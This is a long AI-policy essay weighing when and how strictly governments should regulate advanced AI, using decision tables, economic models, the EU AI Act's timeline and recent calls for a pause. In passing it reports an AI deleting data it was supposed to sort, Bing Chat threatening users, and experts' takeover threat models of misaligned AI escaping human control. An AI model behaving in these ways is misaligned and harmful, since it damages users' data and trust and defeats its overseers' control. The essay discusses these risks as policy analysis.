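In AI policy, this argument has mostly been about the probability of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government needs probabilities it can justify to the public, and that these could come from only three sources. The first is records of similar events, which insurers use, but there are none here. The second is a reliable physical model, which astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a model of AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

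A forecaster's good track record is also weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing that the other was better would still take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare policy based on such estimates to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

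In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replied that governments have long regulated risks they could only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He endorses choosing the option with the least bad worst case when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. He also thinks we can roughly estimate the risk by breaking it into the chances that somebody builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each part has some precedent. Machines already beat people at chess, one AI system that was supposed to sort data deleted it instead, and people have driven many less capable species to extinction.

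Multiplying the three parts is of limited help, because if each could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the product could be anywhere from 0.8% to 51%. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If he means the 2023 AI Impacts survey, he overstates the result, because between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on how the question was worded. His general point, that a risk can be serious enough to act on before anyone can measure it, doesn't depend on the multiplication or the survey. He accepts that regulation might still be wrong if its own uncertain costs were larger.

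Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. The principle could also count against leaving AI companies alone, since doing so exposes people to a risk that they might reasonably reject. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate these risks, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase them.

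Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations are more cautious than their argument suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These belong in the "prepare" row. Tokson's example of a good first step, a Californian bill that would have set basic safety requirements for the most advanced models, was also fairly modest. The two sides disagree most about what should come next. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification, especially for restrictions on companies whose products other people might misuse.

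Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer go further and object to precaution as a starting point. They think that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. They argue that a policy designed around the worst case can also prevent the best case. Thierer worries that the United States will lose its lead over China because of fear. The history of encryption gives their view some support. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping after the restrictions ended. But dealing with harms as they appear works only if there is time to respond after the first serious one.

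### Which numbers each side would change

Sarma and colleagues give the arguments for and against the common claim that preparing too little for AI does more harm than preparing too much. The figures in the table reflect this claim, since waiting can turn out 85 worse than the best policy and strict rules at most 30 worse. One reason to distrust such figures is that officials can easily give too little weight to the costs of excessive precaution, which are spread thinly over many firms and years. If AI causes a disaster, by contrast, everyone will see that the government failed to prepare.

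Each camp can be understood as wanting to change particular entries. The last column shows how much an entry would have to change, with the others fixed, before preparing was no longer the policy with the lowest expected loss at a 28% chance of early arrival.

| Entry | Who would change it | When the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, early: 100 | Weitzman and Tokson would want room for a far higher figure; Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify one | Below 53, waiting is cheapest |
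| Prepare, early: 40 | People who think light measures would fail would raise it | Above 79, strict rules are cheapest |
| Prepare, late: 5 | People who think light rules will grow would raise it | Above 20, strict rules are cheapest |
| Strict rules, early: 15 | Kapoor and Narayanan would raise it | No increase changes the choice |
| Strict rules, late: 30 | Castro, McLaughlin and Thierer would raise it; supporters of strict rules would lower it | Below 15, strict rules are cheapest |

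Assigning a greater loss to waiting doesn't by itself strengthen the case for strict rules, because preparing already had a smaller loss than waiting. Supporters of strict rules have to argue that preparation would leave much of the harm in place. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and leave society less able to cope when the technology spread. If these effects raised the loss from strict rules after an early arrival above 40, preparing would be better in both columns, and no sensible decision rule would recommend strict rules.

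To make the case for waiting, people who expect light rules to grow stricter must show that both preparing and strict rules cost more than the table assumes. If preparing cost more than 20 after a late arrival and nothing else changed, strict rules would have the lowest expected cost, because at a probability of 28% they cost slightly less than waiting. With late-arrival costs of 25 for preparing and 50 for strict rules, waiting has the lowest expected cost, at 28 compared with 29 for preparing and 40 for strict rules.

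For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared. They don't extend this to every precaution. They consider aggressive near-term safety requirements sensible only if timelines are short. They also warn that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations would not be ready in time, which would raise the 40. A government can investigate that entry more easily than most of the others, by rehearsing its emergency plans and timing how long they take to work.

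## Deciding when to act

In the table of hypothetical losses, a government chooses once between waiting, preparing and imposing strict rules. A real government can wait two years and choose again when it knows more. Whether that is wise depends on how much it will learn by then, what it will still be able to change, and how long a new rule takes to prepare.

### Too early to know, too late to change

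In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that new technologies create. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but does not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could still have shaped the whole industry, but it did not know to worry about smog.

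Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. His advice applies to rules as well as technologies.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks builds up slowly. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition, from February 2026, still treats this as a central problem. The evidence dilemma is in one way worse than Collingridge's, where regulating late is expensive, because a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe is useless if the catastrophe happens first.

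*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a lot of evidence before acting makes it harder to get any. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore find that nobody is collecting it.

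Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to move quickly on requirements to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States one.

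Many people who call for evidence first could accept light rules such as a duty to report accidents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on advanced models in 2024. But Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and a duty to report accidents commits a government to little. The main disagreement is about whether light rules will stay light. Casper and colleagues reply that if reports from companies lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded legislators. That is a fair answer to someone who fears what the reports will reveal, but a weaker one to someone who thinks agencies tend to expand regardless of what they find.

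### Option value

Economists call what a government gains by waiting "option value", the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice gives up this value, a loss that is easy to overlook. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people may later learn that the land is worth more untouched, developing it now takes away their chance to preserve it.

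Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system to run hospitals' emergency departments. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe and does harm of 30. Allowing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting would be better if researchers will know in a year whether the system is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit only from 10 to 9. The government could then allow the system only if it is safe, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If it waited and learned nothing, allowing the system would be worth only 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, so the option value is 7.2 − 1.2 = 6.

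The case for waiting depends on the harm being hard to undo. If the government could limit the harm from an unsafe system to 3 by withdrawing it in time, allowing the system now would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting.

The same reasoning can count against regulation. A rule may be as hard to reverse as a technology, because companies invest in complying with it and officials build careers on enforcing it. A rule can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient while a treatment is on hold. Keeping options open therefore means choosing whichever course is easier to reverse. For AI, this must be judged measure by measure, so the principle doesn't support or oppose early rules in general. A government can drop a reporting duty fairly easily, but nobody can recall a model once its files are on thousands of private computers.

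The prospect of knowing more later is a reason to be careful now only under a particular condition, as Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000. In their model, people consume something that may do damage later, such as fossil fuel, and scientists will discover how harmful it is before people decide how much more to use. Expecting this discovery has two opposing effects. It makes future consumption less predictable, since bad news will force people to cut back, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. But people will also make better choices later, so they have less need to sacrifice today.

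For a widely used family of welfare functions, the first effect is larger only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. If *u*(*c*) is the welfare from consumption *c*, the condition is

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′)

The left side measures prudence, and the fraction in brackets measures risk aversion. For welfare of −1/*c*, the measure that reproduced Weitzman's example of a life-ending catastrophe, prudence is 3/*c* and risk aversion is 2/*c*. The condition fails because 3/*c* is less than twice 2/*c*. For someone with Weitzman's alarming view of catastrophes, the prospect of better science is therefore, by itself, a reason to be less cautious today.

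In the model behind this result, people can still cut back after bad news, but they cannot undo past damage, which is a separate reason for caution. The model also leaves out disasters that happen before the scientists finish, so the result is narrower than it sounds. The case for acting early on AI has to rest on those two possibilities, because expecting to learn more is not enough.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

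In the hospital example, researchers found out whether the system was safe without anyone using it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman similarly assume in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that society learns about a new technology's danger over time, however much it uses the technology. In their model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that adopt it can't easily switch back. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can even justify slower adoption, because society has more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage, and a single tax on all sectors only partly corrects this, because some sectors are riskier than others.

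Joshua Gans reached a different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by assuming instead that regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI. Regulators then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. Gans finds that the case for speed is stronger if society can reverse adoption when something goes wrong.

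The hospital example gives the same result. If only use can show whether the system is safe, a government that waits a year takes the same risk for a smaller benefit, so waiting is worth 1.2, compared with 2 for allowing the system now. Allowing it in a tenth of hospitals for the first year is better than either. If the system is unsafe, the harm is 3 instead of 30. If it is safe, those hospitals provide a tenth of the first year's benefit, and the other hospitals start using it a year later. The expected value is 0.8 × 9.1 − 0.2 × 3, or about 6.7.

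A small trial helps only if it does little harm. That is plausible for medical errors or biased hiring software, where harm grows roughly in proportion to use. It is much less plausible for a model that can help design a pathogen, since one user may be enough to cause great harm, or for an AI that its developer can't control. It is also hard to learn about rare disasters from use. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

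Gans's argument also depends on someone recording what goes wrong. If companies handle incidents as Microsoft handled Bing Chat's threats, regulators will learn far less from faster adoption than Gans assumes. People who want AI to spread quickly so that society can learn from it therefore have a good reason to support the reporting duties Casper and colleagues propose.

### Growth, lives and extinction

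Charles Jones considers extinction directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), while the two models above don't cover it in much detail. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained, but consumption then stops growing.

In Jones's model, each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% from then on and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile while 10% is more than 1% × *v*, so people should stop when *v* reaches 10. It starts at about 6, and how fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10. By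 then people are 55 times as rich, and the chance that everyone has died is about a third. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as with −1/*c* plus a constant, *v* reaches 10 after only four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit for *v* is 5, which is below its starting value, so people should never start.

These answers range from never to 40 years, depending on inputs that nobody can measure well. The model is more useful for explaining why rich societies might want to be more careful than poor ones, since they gain less from extra consumption and have as much to lose.

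AI might also help people live longer, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026) bases the case for speed on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on a risky operation, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below 97%.

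This figure compares launching now with never launching, and it depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60).

Bostrom's models of timing are more useful, because in them people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. A simplified version shows what decides the length of the wait. If *P* is the chance of catastrophe, *r* is the share of it that safety research removes each year, and *m* is the yearly death rate, people should launch when

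*P*/(1 − *P*) = *m*/*r*

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the benefit and harm of waiting are equal when the risk, *P*, is 20%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by two percentage points, and about the same share of people would die while waiting. If the risk starts at 50%, this means waiting about nine years for it to fall to 20%.

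The 20% risk of killing everyone at which people should launch is startlingly high, partly because Bostrom assumes that one in 40 people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because deaths are concentrated among the old rather than equally likely at every age. With that rate, the risk at which people should launch falls to about 7%. It would rise again during a long wait as the people now alive grew older, but for delays of a few years, Bostrom's assumption overstates the deaths from waiting by a factor of about three.

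In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year. In a version with safety tests, he finds it better to choose the date based on the results than to fix it in advance, though the tests he models can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The plan also requires a company or government to pause just when the reward for going ahead is greatest.

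Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. Research may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance abruptly afterward. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are reasons to time a pause carefully, but most of them are weak arguments against preparing for one.

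Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, which is the biggest omission in his analysis. He cites his own 2003 work showing that very long delays can be right for someone who also counts future generations. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for online discussion opens with a reminder that it leaves out other important factors, and he writes that the analysis does not on its own imply particular policies. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The analysis does establish that delay loses lives if advanced AI would save them, so someone who wants a long pause must either expect it to reduce the risk a good deal or care about people who do not yet exist.

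### What two years' delay costs

These models assume that people can act as soon as they decide to. In practice, a rule takes time to prepare, and the harm it is meant to prevent may happen first. Suppose a harmful event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, and a rule to prevent it takes three years to prepare. If work starts now, the chance that the event happens before the rule is ready is 27% (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). If work starts in two years, the chance is 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

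Starting now therefore lowers the chance of being too late by 14 percentage points, but it also means paying for the rule for two more years. If the rule costs *C* a year and averts a loss of *L*, starting now is worthwhile when 0.14 × *L* is greater than 2 × *C*, that is, when the loss averted is more than about 14 times the rule's yearly cost.

The hazard rate can change over time. The table shows the same calculation for the three invented forecasters of transformative AI, assuming work starts either at the end of 2026 or two years later.

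| | AI arrives before the rule if work starts now | AI arrives first if work starts in two years | Loss averted must exceed yearly cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% hazard rate | 27% | 41% | 14 |
| First forecaster | 65% | 75% | 20 |
| Second forecaster | 28% | 43% | 13 |
| Third forecaster | 8% | 13% | 40 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 33% | 43% | 20 |

The first forecaster expects AI soonest but has a weaker reason than the second to start now on a rule that takes three years to prepare. Most of the first forecaster's probability falls before the rule could be ready, so it would usually come too late. Starting now helps only if AI arrives in 2030 or 2031, when a rule started now would be in force but one started later would not. Sarma and colleagues call the possibility that AGI arrives within one to four years an argument for urgency, which is right for measures that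 can be ready in time. With a one-year lead time, the factor for the mixture falls from 20 to about 10.

The earlier loss figures can give a sense of scale. If AI arrived early, preparing reduced the loss by 60 compared with waiting, and strict rules reduced it by 85. If AI arrived late, preparing added 5 to the loss and strict rules added 30. Spread over five years, those additions are 1 a year for preparing and 6 a year for strict rules. Preparing therefore averts a loss 60 times what it adds each year, far above the 20 times that the mixture requires. Strict rules avert only about 14 times what they add each year, which is too little.

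The calculation assumes that the government keeps paying for the rule after the event has happened. If the cost stops then, the factor at a constant 10% hazard rate falls from 14 to 10. The calculation also ignores interest and assumes that the rule doesn't affect when the event happens. Finally, it treats the lead time as certain, although legislation often runs late. A delay of 16 months would raise the chance of being too late from 27% to 37%.

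The most important omission is that a government that starts in two years may have learned enough to write a better rule. Suppose the later rule would prevent all of the harm and the earlier one only 80%. If the government cannot amend the earlier rule, that rule prevents 0.8 × 0.73, or 58%, of the expected loss, and the later one prevents 59%. Waiting is then slightly better, even before counting the money saved. But if the government can amend the earlier rule as it learns more, starting now is better again. How easily legislators can change a rule may therefore matter as much as when they start.

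Preparing a rule is also a much smaller commitment than bringing it into force. A government can spend three years drafting the text and training inspectors, then decide whether it still wants the rule. If it doesn't, it has paid only for the preparation, so the reasons for waiting apply much less to the preparation than to the rule itself.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best test so far of regulating early. The European Commission published a draft in April 2021 that sorted AI systems by intended use, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. The draft set no duties for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of different things. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They added separate duties for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

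Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites the Act as an example of rules that take years to make for a technology that changes in months, and warns that the Act may have been premature and could lock the EU into the wrong approach. The draft did miss the kind of AI that turned out to be most important, much as the royal commission missed smog. But legislators already had a bill to which they could add duties for that kind of AI. These duties took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the European Commission could enforce them a year after that. A law started from nothing in late 2022 is unlikely to have been faster.

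The Act took effect in stages, and Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the original dates. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, changed several of them.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
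| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
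| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadlines for the duties most relevant to advanced AI did not change. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

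The EU's high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards for complying with them were late, and member states were late in appointing the national authorities that would enforce them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these appointments were due by August 2025, and that a year later only a few member states had told the Commission whom to contact. Because of these delays, drafting the text early did not help much, and this part of the Act will now apply more than six and a half years after the first draft.

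The Omnibus is also evidence against the objection that nobody will be able to change an early rule later. The Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the change took only about nine months. Legislators had a strong incentive to hurry because the old deadline for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before that. They mostly relaxed the Act, but they also added the ban on sexual images and gave the AI Office more powers.

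Postponement has lasting effects, however. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin must follow them only if its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without following the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

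## Deciding how strict the rules should be

A government that decides to act early still has to decide how much to forbid. The table of hypothetical losses included only waiting, preparing and strict rules. In practice, a government can regulate in smaller steps, taking the less burdensome ones without committing itself to the more burdensome ones.

### From reporting duties to a ban

The mildest step is to make companies disclose what they are doing. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If advanced AI arrives late, companies will have spent some staff time and given up a little commercial secrecy. If it arrives early, officials may learn about a problem while they can still act, although a report won't stop an accident. Legislators can repeal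 a reporting duty fairly easily, since few businesses come to depend on it.

Mandatory testing is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, partly by having testers try to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Testing can delay a release and takes up the time of scarce specialists. It works well only against dangers that tests can detect, such as skill at hacking. If the government drops the rule, the testers can move to other work.

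Under licensing, a company needs permission before it releases or even trains a model. The United States came close to this in June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use which version.

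The episode shows that a government can sometimes use its existing powers to restrict a model at once and lift the restriction within weeks. A permanent licensing system would be harder to undo, because companies that hold licences benefit from keeping rivals out. Small firms will have borne most of the cost of licensing if advanced AI arrives late. If it arrives early, licensing protects better than testing alone, because officials can refuse a dangerous model before anyone uses it. The June directive came too late to do this, as both models were already on sale. In a survey that closed just before the directive, the institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

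A limit on the pace of development would slow the whole field, for example by capping the computing power that companies may use for training. The closest real example is narrower: since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to hold back a rival's developers. A general limit would give safety researchers and public bodies more time if advanced AI arrives early, but if it arrives late, the limit will have delayed every useful product that better models would have made possible. Lifting the limit may also be risky, since companies could use the chips and ideas they had accumulated to advance very quickly.

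The strictest step is a pause or ban. The EU already bans certain uses of AI, but a ban on developing more capable systems would affect far more people. The US government set a partial precedent in biology in 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding once officials had agreed on conditions for going ahead, including a new review process, but that took until 2017, and the pause covered only government-funded work. Few laws would let a government halt AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty legal instruments and found halting provisions in seven.

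### Which steps pay under which forecast

The next table splits the earlier hypothetical losses into these five steps. Each row includes the steps above it. The losses for testing are those used earlier for preparing, and the losses for pace limits are those used earlier for strict rules. "Early" still means that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028.

| Strictest step taken | Loss if AI arrives early | Loss if AI arrives late | Chance of early arrival that justifies adding the step |
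|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | |
| Disclosure | 80 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Testing | 40 | 5 | 9.1% |
| Licensing | 27 | 13 | 38% |
| Pace limits | 15 | 30 | 59% |
| Pause or ban | 10 | 60 | 86% |

Adding licensing to testing, for example, avoids a loss of 13 if AI arrives early and adds a loss of 8 if it arrives late. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, adding licensing is worthwhile when 13*p* is greater than 8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 8/21 (about 38%).

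Weighting the forecasters equally gives a 28% chance, at which the government should require testing but nothing stricter. If it gives the first invented forecaster 60% of the weight, the chance rises to 41% and licensing becomes worthwhile. The first forecaster's own estimate, also 60%, would barely justify pace limits. The third forecaster's estimate of 5% would justify only disclosure for now. But that forecaster sees a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2032, and if similar losses applied to that date, testing would be worthwhile too. Because testers take years to train, even the third forecaster has a reason to start training them early.

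The steps that make sense under every timeline therefore mostly involve finding out what is happening. Sarma and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and permanent funding for evaluators outside the AI companies, with test questions that developers can't see. They also want companies to monitor how much of their own research AI is doing, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Officials will need this information to know what to restrict if advanced AI arrives soon, and it may keep them from imposing strict rules unnecessarily if it doesn't.

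Stricter rules also depend on this expertise. A licensing office with nobody who can test a model has to approve every application, refuse them all or trust what the company says. A government that skipped the early steps because it expected to need a ban would have trouble enforcing it and more trouble deciding when to lift it.

Pace limits and pauses are different because their value depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. A one-year pause in 2027 might be decisive if companies are about to automate AI research. If that is twenty years away, the same pause would delay useful products and leave most of the safety work still to do.

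### The case for strong measures now

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially, after concluding that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They would prefer that the whole industry pause first and that governments then reach an international agreement. Their main reason is that companies are not on track to make AI this capable share human goals. If a company uses a system that doesn't share those goals to build its successors, people may never regain control. They add that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

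Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, reached a similar view that month. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. On the table's figures, that range supports anything from testing to pace limits, but not a pause, which is worthwhile only above 86%. However, they expect far more harm than the table assumes. If every loss after an early arrival were ten times as large, a pause would be worthwhile above 37.5%, and so across nearly all of their range. The mixture's 28% would then justify pace limits but still not a pause. The call for a pause therefore depends as much on the expected harm as on the expected date.

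Some people want to ban the development of superintelligence regardless of when it could arrive. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a possible treaty of this kind, which would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

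The conditions for lifting such a ban are its weak point. If lifting it requires a scientific consensus, a sizeable minority of scientists could keep it in place indefinitely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on what would make it safe to continue, and expects that their answers would contradict one another today.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a temporary slowdown and describes it in a detailed story. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if the agreement fails. Companies continue to build better systems throughout, so the agreement limits the pace of AI development without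 banning it. Even with the delay, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year.

The benefit of a slowdown depends on how people use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This part depends on how far companies go, regardless of how long they take. The paper adds up the hazards of all the steps and converts the total, *H*, into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. One of the AI Futures Project's worked examples, which the paper uses, has a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, corresponding to an *H* of 1.39. Suppose all of that hazard came from such steps. Going at half speed would leave the chance at 75% if researchers learned nothing in the extra time. If they learned enough to halve the danger of each step, *H* would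 fall to 0.69 and the chance to 50%.

Many people who build AI want at least the option of slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request is modest because it leaves open when to use the tools. One comment published with the statement warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

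AI researchers in general seem to lean the same way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People in that majority might support very different rules, from longer safety tests before each release to a worldwide ban. Researchers also have no special knowledge of what everyone else would lose from a slowdown.

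The American public is uneasy too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Strict rules might therefore be popular, but the questions didn't cover what people would give up for them.

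### The case against, and the replies

Opponents of strict rules worry that such rules concentrate power. If only a few companies can get a licence, those companies face less competition, and the officials who grant licences gain influence over a technology that everyone needs. Supporters worry that a race would also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project argues that even if companies learned to control superintelligence, one person or a tiny group would command the only such systems for some months. That is why *AI 2040* would make research public and help other companies catch up.

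But openness conflicts with control. In an online discussion of the plan, one critic argued that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on big data centres useless. The critic wanted secrecy laws like those for nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that such laws would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter measures if they gained political support. Another participant noted that if the American and Chinese governments both knew such a method and kept it secret, each could use it without the other knowing. Rules strict enough to stop dangerous research would therefore probably give a few officials the kind of power the plan tries to prevent.

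Strict rules can also take useful tools away from defenders. A hospital using Fable 5 to find flaws in its software in June 2026 would have lost access to the model for weeks, while criminals kept using other models. Supporters of a pause can reply that it would apply to new models. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, defenders would keep the tools they have and attackers would not get better ones. This is a good defense of a pause on development, but not of a licensing rule that withdraws a model already in use.

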